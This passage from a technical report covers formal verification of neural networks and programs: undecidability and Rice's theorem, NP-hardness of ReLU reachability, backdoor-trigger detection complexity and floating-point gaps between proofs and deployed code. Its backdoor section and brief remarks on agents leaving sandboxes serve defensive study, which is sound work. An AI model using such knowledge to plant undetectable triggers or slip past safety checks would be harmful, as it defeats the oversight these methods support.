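Dantsin and Wolpert state a general form of Rice's theorem that makes it possible to name the exact condition that networks fail. Suppose we number all the devices of some kind, such as all Turing machines or all networks of a certain type, and encode their inputs and outputs as whole numbers. The theorem applies if two translations exist, each of which an algorithm can carry out:

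- from every device to a Turing machine that computes the same function;
- from every Turing machine to a device that computes the same function.

If both exist, every nontrivial extensional property of the devices is undecidable.

Any ReLU network with rational weights can be translated into a Turing machine, since any computer can run it. Robustness and output bounds are also nontrivial and extensional, as Rice's theorem requires. But not every Turing machine can be translated into a ReLU network, for two reasons. First, a network returns an output for every input, so it cannot match a machine that runs forever on some inputs. Second, even when a function is defined for every input, a ReLU network can compute it only if it is continuous and made of finitely many linear pieces. For example, a Turing machine can easily square every whole number, but no ReLU network can, because a network's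 output grows at most in proportion to a large input, while x² grows faster.

Some questions about what a program computes are undecidable even for programs that always halt. Primitive recursive functions are those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is known when the loop starts. They always halt, and *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (2016) notes that Rice's theorem is false for them. For instance, whether such a function returns 0 on the input 0 is a nontrivial extensional question that can be decided by running the function once. But the same paper proves that no algorithm can decide whether a primitive recursive function is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs.

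Even a function that always finishes can have undecidable properties. Take a function that receives a number n, runs some program a on an input i for n steps, and returns 1 if a has halted by then and 0 otherwise. It always finishes, but it returns 0 for every n exactly when a never halts on i, so deciding whether it always returns 0 would solve the halting problem. The problem is undecidable because n has no upper limit, so the function can run a for any number of steps. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) identifies exactly which properties of these functions remain decidable.

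*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* makes the stronger claim that making halting decidable also makes other nontrivial properties decidable. This is true if inputs have a limited length, as in the paper's feedforward example, but not for always-halting programs in general.

Undecidability does not carry over to ReLU networks, even when their inputs range over all real numbers, because finitely many activation patterns cover all inputs and each pattern has a single linear formula.

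### The stronger version: systems with loops

The view is much more plausible for the systems in which networks operate. A language model produces text by running the same network once for each token (a word or part of a word) until it produces an end marker. Melo and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the model will ever produce this marker, so developers force a stop after a fixed number of steps. An agent runs the model inside another loop, where it acts, observes the result and acts again. This outer loop may have no limit, and a judge that approves each output separately may not verify what the agent does over a thousand of them.

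Programs can be translated into networks that have loops and unlimited memory. Dantsin and Wolpert use this translation to prove Rice's theorem for recurrent networks that need not halt, and Bollig's notes also contain an undecidability result for recurrent networks. The same limit applies to testing. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) studies trained agents that work on an unbounded grid, with test inputs of up to 5,000 digits. It proves that no algorithm can take any two such agents and return a length L such that, if they agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs. The paper avoids this problem by extracting a small discrete controller from the trained network and verifying the controller.

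Gumbau Mezquita takes the argument furthest, arguing that a system general enough to count as AGI must be able to run any program, and that no algorithm can therefore certify its safety. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for a system that rewrites itself, no algorithm can always tell from a certificate of the current version's safety whether the next version will be safe.

The theorems are about all such systems taken together, however, and the step from there to each single system repeats the mistake about classes. Let `run(p, x)` be a function that runs any program p on an input x, and consider this one:

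```
def capped(p, x):
    return min(run(p, x), 100)
```

This can carry out any computation with a yes-or-no answer, so it is as general as any computer for such questions, yet it obviously never returns more than 100. Melo and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. Gumbau Mezquita counts such safeguards as sacrifices of generality or exactness, and for many tasks they may well be. A rule against causing harm over a long series of actions is harder to enforce than a limit on a number.

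A better way to apply undecidability to one fixed system is to ask a separate question about each input. Deciding whether `capped` returns an answer for a given p and x is the halting problem again, even though `capped` itself never changes. The same problem arises for an agent that runs whatever code its users supply. Its developers may be able to prove that it never leaves its sandbox, but if the agent had unlimited memory, no algorithm could predict for every task whether it would finish.

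Real computers have limited memory, so Melo and colleagues argue that restricting AI to finite, halting systems restores decidability. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. On this view, checking one finite machine gives no guarantee about whatever the system turns itself into next. But the theorem covers structures of every finite size. If the hardware sets a memory limit that the system cannot change, the system has finitely many possible successors, and the question is decidable again. Deciding it may still be impractical, because a machine with M bits of memory can have 2^M states.

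### Proofs of individual programs

Particular programs can be proved correct despite undecidability, and Dantsin and Wolpert write that negative results of this kind do not preclude verified software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the part of a system that controls access to the hardware and keeps applications apart. Kleppmann gives its size as 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the kernel's proofs, completed a proof that seL4 on the AArch64 processor architecture stops applications from learning information without authorisation. Earlier proofs for AArch64 covered functional correctness and integrity. All of these proofs depend on stated assumptions.

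Such work now takes much less effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working on their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs built from these libraries and show that they exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. More than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs fall under that limit, too many to test individually.

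A programmer usually has some reason to think that handwritten code works, and a proof can often follow that reason, whereas nobody chooses a trained network's weights with a proof in mind. In principle, this does not matter for a feedforward ReLU network, because a decision procedure works without such a hint. It matters more for an agent with an unlimited loop, where somebody would have to find an invariant. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building the guarantee into the design, for example with a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

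## The view that feedforward verification is decidable but costly

A feedforward network's program needs no loop invariants, so a computer can carry out the whole proof automatically. The proof can require a lot of computation because the number of cases can double with every ReLU node.

### Weakest preconditions without loops

For loop-free code, three rules are enough to compute the weakest precondition of a requirement Q (the least that guarantees Q afterwards), starting from the last line:

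- For an assignment, replace the variable in Q with the right-hand side, as in Hoare logic.
- For an if-statement, compute the condition for each branch. Then either the test holds together with the condition for the "if" branch, or the test fails and the condition for the "else" branch holds.
- For several lines in a row, apply the rules to the last line and treat the result as the requirement for the line before it.

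With a `while` loop this breaks down, because nobody knows in advance how many times to apply the rules to the loop body.

Take the program for Bollig's maximum network. It sets h1, h2 and h3 to the ReLUs of x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂, and returns y = h1 + h2 − h3. We want to prove that y is at least x₁ and at least x₂. Working backwards:

1. Before the last line, h1 + h2 − h3 must be at least x₁ and at least x₂.
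2. The lines for h3 set it to −x₂ if x₂ is negative and to 0 otherwise. So the sum that must be at least x₁ and x₂ is h1 + h2 + x₂ if x₂ is negative, and h1 + h2 if it is not.
3. The lines for h2 set it to 0 if x₂ is negative and to x₂ otherwise. Both cases now give the same sum, h1 + x₂. It is at least x₁ and x₂ exactly when h1 is at least x₁ − x₂ and at least 0.
4. The lines for h1 set it to x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and to 0 otherwise. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. If not, it becomes 0 ≥ x₁ − x₂ and 0 ≥ 0. All four inequalities hold in their case.

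The weakest precondition is therefore "true", which means the requirement holds for every pair of real numbers. A network that returned the maximum plus a million would also meet this requirement, so a full specification must add that y equals one of the inputs. The same cases prove this, since y = h1 + x₂ equals x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise.

Substituting one weighted sum into another gives a weighted sum. Every step therefore stays within linear real arithmetic, the logic of statements that use only addition, multiplication by constants and comparison of real numbers.

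One practical problem is that each if-statement puts two copies of the remaining requirement into the formula, so n ReLU nodes can produce 2ⁿ copies. In the example the copies happened to merge. Bollig avoids the growth by keeping a name for every intermediate value. A node with weighted sum z and output h then contributes

z = (its weighted sum) and ((z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z)),

and the formula for the network joins these pieces with "and". This formula is only about as long as the network itself. But it contains an "or" for every ReLU node, and a verifier still has to work out which combinations of choices are possible.

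### One linear program per activation pattern

Fixing an activation pattern settles every "or" at once. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, summarise the standard procedure, which goes as follows:

1. Choose an activation pattern.
2. Replace each ReLU that is on with its weighted sum, and each ReLU that is off with 0. The network is now a single linear formula.
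3. Make one list of all the inequalities: those for the precondition, those for the unsafe outputs, and those that keep every node on or off as chosen.
4. Check whether any input satisfies the whole list.

The last step is linear programming, which takes polynomial time. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the procedure moves on to the next pattern. Every input has some activation pattern, so if no pattern gives a counterexample, the property is proved. The procedure is sound and complete, and it always finishes. When a node's weighted sum is exactly zero, "on" and "off" give the same output, so that case can be counted under both.

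Bollig's untidy network from the first section shows the procedure finding a fault. Both inputs lie between 0 and 100, and the output should not exceed 100. Four of the eight patterns are impossible in this square. For the other four, a linear program can also find the largest output:

| h1 | h2 | h3 | Inputs | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | x₁ ≤ x₂, except (0, 0) | 99.79, at (0, 100) |
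| on | on | on | x₁ > x₂ > 0.0885x₁ | 99.48, near (100, 8.85) |
| on | off | on | x₂ ≤ 0.0885x₁, except (0, 0) | 107.90, at (100, 0) |
| off | off | off | only (0, 0) | 0.07 |

Only the pattern with h2 off contains unsafe inputs. The output in that pattern is 1.0783x₁ − 0.9511x₂ + 0.07, which exceeds 100 in a triangle with corners near (92.7, 0), (100, 0) and (100, 8.3). The triangle covers about 0.3% of the square, so a few hundred random tests could easily miss it.

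Three ReLU nodes require at most eight linear programs, one for each pattern of active and inactive nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) aims to verify the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU nodes each and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns. Its verifier avoids checking most of these patterns separately, so such methods can perform much better in practice than the worst case suggests.

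Only the ReLU nodes cause the exponential growth. Sälzer and Lange therefore conclude that verification takes polynomial time for any class of networks with a bounded number of ReLU nodes. For example, verifying a network with at most 20 ReLU nodes requires solving at most 1,048,576 linear programs, however many inputs the network has.

### Counterexamples have short certificates

The procedure also shows that reachability is in NP. If some input leads to an unsafe output, its activation pattern is a short certificate of this. The pattern takes one bit per node, and checking it takes a single linear program, so the difficulty is in finding the right pattern.

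An unsafe input, perhaps a more natural certificate because anyone can run the network on it, is usable only if it takes little space to write down. Inputs are real numbers, which may need infinitely many digits, so one has to show that whenever an unsafe input exists, a short one does too. Sälzer and Lange show this using the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the problem reduces to a linear program with rational coefficients, and a standard theorem guarantees that if such a program has a solution, it has one made of reasonably short fractions.

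Proving that no unsafe input exists is the complement of finding one, so it belongs to coNP, and nobody knows of a type of short certificate that exists for every safe network. This is one reason a verifier can often report a fault with a few numbers, while a proof of safety may have to cover a vast number of cases.

### Why no fast method is likely

Membership in NP doesn't rule out an algorithm that avoids the exponential search. We can show that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist by translating a problem already known to be hard into a question about a network.

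The usual choice is 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a given formula true. The formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a network that counts how many clauses an assignment satisfies. Each variable becomes an input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each variable, the network computes two values:

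- 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1) for the variable itself. This is 0 up to z = ½, rises to 1 at z = 1 and stays there.
- 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z) for its negation. This is 1 up to z = 0, falls to 0 at z = ½ and stays there.

For each clause, the network adds up the values of the three literals to get s and computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). This caps the sum at 1, so a clause with three true literals counts no more than a clause with one. The output node adds up the capped sums.

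With n variables and m clauses, this takes four nodes per variable, two per clause and one for the output, or 4n + 2m + 1 nodes besides the inputs. The example has three variables and two clauses, so its network has 17. Here is what it returns for some inputs:

| (a, b, c) | a or b or c | not a or not b or c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
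| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 2 for (1, 0, 0), so making a true and the other variables false satisfies the formula.

The translation also has to work for inputs other than 0 and 1, because the network accepts all real numbers. Suppose we round every input above ½ to 1 and every other input to 0. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals had the value 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing to the output. Every other clause contributes at most 1, so the output for the original input is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies. The network can therefore reach the output m only if some true-or-false assignment satisfies all m clauses.

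The output never exceeds 1 for a contradictory formula such as (a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a), because a variable and its negation are never both positive.

Any verifier that could quickly decide whether this network's output ever reaches m could also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP. Reachability is NP-complete, and proving that the output always stays below m is coNP-complete. Translating a formula into a network takes little computation, and a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with only 1,201 nodes besides its inputs.

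#### Even very simple networks are hard

It would be natural to hope that restricting the networks makes the problem easy. Sälzer and Lange show that several obvious restrictions don't help. Their simplest construction has one hidden layer and a single output. All inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output is the sum of two parts:

- For each variable, the distance of its input from ½, which two ReLU nodes can compute.
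- For each clause, minus ReLU(1 − s), where s adds x for every plain variable x in the clause and 1 − x for every negated one.

The question is whether the output can equal n/2. The distances add up to n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the clauses can only subtract from this sum. An output of n/2 therefore means every input is a truth value and every clause is true. In the example, n/2 is 1.5. The satisfying input (1, 0, 0) gives 1.5, while (1, 1, 0) gives 0.5 because the clause "not a or not b or c" subtracts 1.

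Verifying feedforward networks is NP-hard even without finely tuned weights. Sälzer and Lange prove this for networks in which every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number. Alsmann and colleagues extend NP-completeness to networks with finite-precision arithmetic, as long as the specifications are linear.

The hard examples come from logical formulas rather than from training, so a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

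### How the proof was completed

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and gave a proof in an appendix. The statement was correct, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the proof.

The argument that verification is in NP used the unsafe input as the certificate, without showing that a short unsafe input always exists. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern as the certificate instead. In a longer version of their paper the following year, they extended the argument to all piecewise linear activation functions and derived the missing bound on the size of the unsafe input.

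The argument for hardness had a more concrete error. It translated 3-SAT into a network with a small component meant to rule out inputs that were not close to 0 or 1. For a small constant ε, the component computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), and the specification accepted any result between 0 and ε. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, so the specification accepts an input halfway between false (0) and true (1).

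This can make a contradiction look satisfiable. The same construction computes each clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of its three literals, and the negation of x as 1 − x. With x = 0.5, both "x or x or x" and "not x or not x or not x" have s = 1.5, so the network outputs 1 for each and counts both as true, although no Boolean assignment satisfies both.

Sälzer and Lange's replacement component computes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the hardness argument slightly differently in an extended version of their paper, but left the gap in the membership argument. Wurm's clause-counting network does not need such a component, because an input of ½ makes both a variable and its negation false.

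### Properties with more than one quantifier

A reachability problem is to determine whether some input has a certain property. Many other requirements have a more complicated form, such as "for every output there is an input that produces it". A ReLU network is a formula of linear real arithmetic, so we can write these requirements as sentences in the same logic, and an algorithm can decide all of them.

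One way to do this is to eliminate the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") one by one. For example, "there is a z between x and y" is true of real numbers exactly when x < y, so x < y can replace it. Ferrante and Rackoff (1975), in *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, gave a procedure of this kind that takes at most doubly exponential time in the length of the sentence. Bollig instead represents real numbers as infinite strings of digits and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the strings that make the formula true.

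Most requirements need only one or two alternating blocks of quantifiers, which makes them much easier than the general case. Complexity theorists sort such problems into the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and coNP. A typical second-level problem asks whether some choice works against every possible response, such as whether a chess player has a move that no reply can refute. Even checking a proposed choice for such a problem is a coNP problem.

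Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that the number of alternations between "there is" and "for every" determines how hard it is to decide sentences about addition and order on the real numbers. Deciding sentences that use only one of these quantifiers is on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy, deciding sentences that switch once is on the second level, and so on.

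Wurm observes that this theorem applies directly to networks. The only extra variables a network's formula needs are for the node values. The input determines those values, so their variables can share the input's quantifier and add no alternation. Writing a property as a formula and counting its quantifier alternations therefore gives an upper limit on its difficulty. The argument that a counterexample has a short certificate is the simplest case.

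Sontag's theorem gives only the upper limit for networks. Showing that a property really is that hard takes a separate construction, and for some properties nobody has found one. Wurm's results for ReLU networks include the following:

| Property | What it requires | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Two networks agree on every input | for every | coNP-complete |
| Monotonicity | Raising a chosen input never lowers the output | for every | coNP-complete |
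| Non-interference | Changing the secret inputs never changes the output | for every | coNP-complete |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing a protected attribute never changes the category | for every | coNP-complete |
| Universal vulnerability | Every input has a close neighbour in another category | for every, there is | at most second level |
| Backdoor trigger | Some small patch forces a chosen category on every input | there is, for every | complete for second level |

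Some of these results are older. Wurm had already classified equivalence and monotonicity in earlier papers.

#### Equivalence, monotonicity and non-interference

The clause-counting network gives short proofs that these three properties are hard. Let M be its output for a formula with m clauses, and let g = ReLU(M − (m − 1)). If no assignment satisfies the formula, M never exceeds m − 1, so g is 0 everywhere. If some assignment satisfies it, g is 1 at that assignment and 0 at other inputs, such as when every variable is ½.

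- **Equivalence:** g is equivalent to a network that always returns 0 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.
- **Non-interference:** If all inputs are secret, the output must not depend on anything, so it must be constant. The network g is constant exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.
- **Monotonicity:** Add an input t between 0 and 1 and return ReLU(g − t). If g is 0 everywhere, the output is always 0 and never falls. If g has a positive value c somewhere, then raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0.

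To check non-interference, a verifier compares two copies of the network that receive the same public inputs and different secret ones, and determines whether their outputs always agree. A tool that decides equivalence can do this once someone writes the code to set up the copies. Monotonicity, which regulators care about, also needs no new kind of solver. In credit scoring, for example, a risk score should not fall when a risk factor rises.

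Exact non-interference is usually too strict for a trained network. As Wurm points out, if the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will almost certainly depend on it a little, and even a tiny dependence violates the property. A more useful requirement is that two groups of inputs produce nearly the same set of outputs, so that every output from one group has a close match among the outputs from the other. This adds a "there is" after the "for every", which raises the known upper bound on the problem's complexity to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

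#### Backdoors

A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, which makes it choose the attacker's category. To detect the backdoor, a verifier must determine whether some single patch makes the network put every image containing it in that category.

If each pixel of the patch has finitely many possible values, a verifier could try every patch. A black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 2⁹ = 512 versions, and each needs one ordinary verification run, but a patch of 10 × 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, which is too many to try.

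Wurm proves that no method can avoid this kind of search in general. The proof is a reduction that splits the variables of a formula into two groups. The patch determines the values of one group, and the rest of the image determines the values of the other. The network outputs the attacker's category unless every clause is true, so a patch is a trigger exactly when no choice of the remaining pixels satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a patch exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

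Therefore, no algorithm can detect triggers with polynomially many calls to an ordinary robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. A collapse would mean that the hierarchy's higher levels are no harder than its lower ones, which most complexity theorists doubt. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but the proof assumes that the hierarchy does not collapse.

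The reduction fails if pixels can take any real value. For example, the clause (u or not u or u) is true whether u is 1 or 0, but at u = ½ both u and its negation have the value 0, so the network counts the clause as false. A patch can therefore block a clause with a value that corresponds to neither true nor false. Nobody knows whether detection is as hard with real-valued patches as with patches limited to finitely many values.

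Practical detection tools often search over continuous values so they can follow gradients. Wurm suggests that they may then find "triggers" that no realisable patch could produce, and that this could explain some of their false alarms. So far the evidence is a single artificial formula. The definition also excludes any backdoor that fails on even one permitted image, although an attacker may be satisfied with one that nearly always works.

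### When the weights are unknown

All these problems treat the weights as fixed. But radiation or a deliberate attack can change the weights in memory, and analog chips never hold them exactly. An engineer may therefore want to know whether any weight error within a given tolerance could cause an unsafe output.

Treating the weights as unknowns changes the arithmetic of reachability. A node multiplies its weights by the values it receives, which gives a linear formula if the weights are known but products of unknowns if they are not. For example, take a network with its input fixed at 1 and two nodes in a row, without activation functions, that both multiply by the same weight w. The output is w², so if w can lie anywhere between 1 and 2, the output is exactly 2 only when w = √2, which cannot be written as a fraction. The argument that every solution has a short certificate therefore no longer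 works.

Reachability with uncertain weights belongs to the existential theory of the reals, which asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It is still decidable, but it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and possibly harder. Wurm proves that it is complete for the existential theory of the reals, even for networks without activation functions. When the weights are known, such networks are easy to verify with a single linear program, because the whole network is one linear formula.

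Better hardware would not remove the difficulty, because the result still holds when the tolerances shrink as the network grows. Engineers also cannot simply add the weights as extra unknowns to an existing complete verifier, because its constraints are linear.

The proof needs some weights to appear in two places, which is common in convolutional networks because they reuse the same weights across an image. The complexity is unknown if every weight appears only once, or if only one weight can be wrong. If the weights can take only finitely many listed values, as in digital memory, reachability is again in NP, because the faulty weights and an activation pattern form a short certificate. The result therefore applies most directly to analog chips, where every weight can be slightly off at once.

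### The matching results for loop-free programs

The NP-completeness argument for ReLU networks extends to any loop-free program that takes real-valued inputs, assigns only weighted sums to its variables, and compares only weighted sums in its if-statements. A path through the program corresponds to an activation pattern. Checking whether some input follows that path and ends in an unsafe output again takes only one linear program, so reachability is in NP. It is also NP-hard, because every ReLU network can be written as such a program. Reachability is therefore NP-complete for both these programs and ReLU networks, and proving correctness or equivalence is coNP-complete for both.

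This holds even for programs that no ReLU network can reproduce, such as the earlier `step` function with its jump from 0 to 1. The match is closer still for programs on true-or-false values, since a 3-SAT formula is already a loop-free program:

```
def formula(a, b, c):
    return (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)
```

Whether such a function can ever return `True` is the original NP-complete problem, which Stephen Cook identified in 1971.

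The program's length must be measured with its loops unrolled, because the certificate needs an entry for every if-statement in every copy of a loop's body. Feedforward networks need no unrolling, because their layers are already written out.

Loop-free programs that also multiply their inputs together correspond to networks with unknown weights. On real numbers, reachability for these programs is complete for the existential theory of the reals, so it is harder but still decidable. On whole numbers of any size, it is undecidable even without a loop. This program is an example of the kind:

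```
def cubes(x, y, z):
    if x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z == 42: return 1
    else:                           return 0
```

The absence of loops is not enough to make verification decidable. For example, a program without loops can take any three integers and return 1 if their cubes sum to 42, and 0 otherwise. Whether it ever returns 1 was an open question until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with 17-digit numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich finished proving that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every polynomial equation. Verification is decidable for ReLU networks with known weights because, besides having no loops, they use linear arithmetic and take real numbers as inputs.

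## The view that the deployed code is what must be verified

The decision procedure for ReLU networks assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the computers that run these networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation. Strictly speaking, a proof over the real numbers is therefore about a different program from the one that runs.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the implementation gap. They point out that most papers on network verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the mathematical model extends to the code. They would accept either verification of the code itself or a proof that the model's guarantee extends to it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) go further and argue that the full-precision model is the wrong target for verification.

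### How rounding changes a program

Most machine learning libraries use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. Such a number has 24 significant binary digits, so the format includes every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 but not 2²⁴ + 1. That sum lies halfway between two available numbers, 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. As a result,

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

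The same thing can happen in a network with one input:

```
def tiny(x):
    h1 = relu(x)
    h2 = relu(x)
    return relu(h1 - h2 + 1)
```

Over the real numbers, this network returns 1 for every x. On a computer, the answer for x = 2²⁴ depends on how the code adds up the three terms in the last line:

| Order of operations | Intermediate result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (h1 + 1) − h2 | 2²⁴ + 1, rounded to 2²⁴ | 0 |
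| (h1 − h2) + 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h1 + (1 − h2) | 1 − 2²⁴, which is exact | 1 |

ReLU leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, so any later layer would receive the full difference. A proof over the real numbers that the output is always 1 is correct, but code that uses the first order violates the property. In 64-bit arithmetic, all three orders give 1 for this input, and the problem starts only at 2⁵³.

Rounding normally changes the result of each operation by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 0.000006%. Errors of this size are usually negligible in the final answer, but they matter when large numbers cancel and leave a small one, as in the example, or when a property holds by a very small margin.

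Rounding can also break a property even when the order of operations is fixed. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, it never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.0000029, because adding 1 to the larger number rounds the denominator up.

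### One network file, many programs

Developers commonly exchange networks in the ONNX file format, which most verifiers also read. Cordeiro and colleagues note that ONNX does not fully specify the order of operations. There are three ways to add three numbers in pairs, and more than 34 million ways to add ten.

Several other details depend on where the network runs. Parallel hardware can add partial sums in a different order on each run. Some software chooses between several algorithms for the same convolution, or merges neighbouring layers to save time. Mathematical libraries differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

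The translation from network to program earlier in this report implicitly settled all of this by writing the sum in one particular order. An ONNX file corresponds to a large family of programs that compute the same function over the real numbers but slightly different functions on a computer. To verify "the code", someone must first establish which of these programs will run.

### Proofs that fail for the running network

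In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that this gap can invalidate verification results in practice. They trained two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs, and checked them with the complete verifier MIPVerify. They looked for pairs of similar images where MIPVerify certified the network as robust around one image, but the running network classified the other differently.

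They tried 32 images from each data set with five methods of computing a convolution and found such a pair in 82 of the 320 cases. Every method failed in some cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while a method based on matrix multiplication on a graphics processor failed in 8 of 64.

These figures overstate the risk for ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard had adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They also tried the digit images on CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the adjusted ones, so its looser bounds happened to provide a safety margin. However, Jia and Rinard could still mislead CROWN with a network designed for the purpose.

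#### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding. Some tools account for this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds are correct for the exact network despite this rounding. They call it practically sound if its bounds are correct for the deployed network's outputs in the environment where that network runs.

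The `tiny` network shows how a verifier can have the first property without the second. Suppose a tool tracks the range of each value for the input 2²⁴, with careful rounding, and subtracts h2 from h1 before adding 1. It finds the difference is exactly 0 and the output is exactly 1. These bounds are correct for the real numbers, and no step needed rounding. But code that adds 1 before subtracting h2 returns 0, which is outside the bounds.

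Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks they had designed to behave differently in different computing environments, and found that none of the verifiers was practically sound. Soundness is a claim about every network a tool accepts, so one false proof refutes it, even if the network is artificial. The result matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier. It doesn't show how often a verifier is wrong about networks that nobody has tampered with.

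#### Ordinary networks

The risk appears to be much smaller for networks trained in the usual way. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates issued by a robustness certifier that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. Any false certificate therefore had to come from rounding in the network.

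On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. The usual tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3, depending on the data set. At those sizes, Murray found no false certificate for any ordinary test image.

Murray then deliberately altered the weights, which reduced each network's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24 certificates for handwritten digits (0.25% of those issued), 204 for images of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for colour photographs (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss cases. The certifier's results were almost the same for the original and altered networks, because the networks barely differ over the real numbers.

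So a real-number proof about an ordinary 32-bit network probably holds for the code too, unless the network satisfies the property by only a very small margin. But testing already provides that kind of assurance, and people use verification to get a stronger guarantee.

### Verifying the code directly

Generated C code specifies the number format and the order of operations, which makes it precise enough for proofs. Tools for verifying ordinary C programs can, in principle, analyze every rounded operation in it.

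In 2023, Manino and colleagues tried six such tools on the 607 safety properties in NeuroCodeBench, with a limit of 15 minutes per property. All six gave many wrong verdicts relative to correct ones, likely because of poor support for C's standard mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the exponential. About half of the "unknown" verdicts were timeouts on the larger networks.

The expanded benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 tasks, 450 safe and 462 unsafe, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. To get correct answers for grading the tools, the researchers ran the code for functions of a single number on every possible 32-bit input. They built other tasks so that the answer was known from the start.

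Some tasks came from a competition in which real-number verifiers had reported 208 of the properties as unsafe. For two of these, none of the reported counterexamples caused a violation in the C code. A real-number verifier may therefore also report faults that the running program does not have.

Manino and colleagues ran eight tools on the new benchmark, again for 15 minutes per task:

| Tool | Correct verdicts | Wrongly "safe" | Wrongly "unsafe" | No verdict |
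|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

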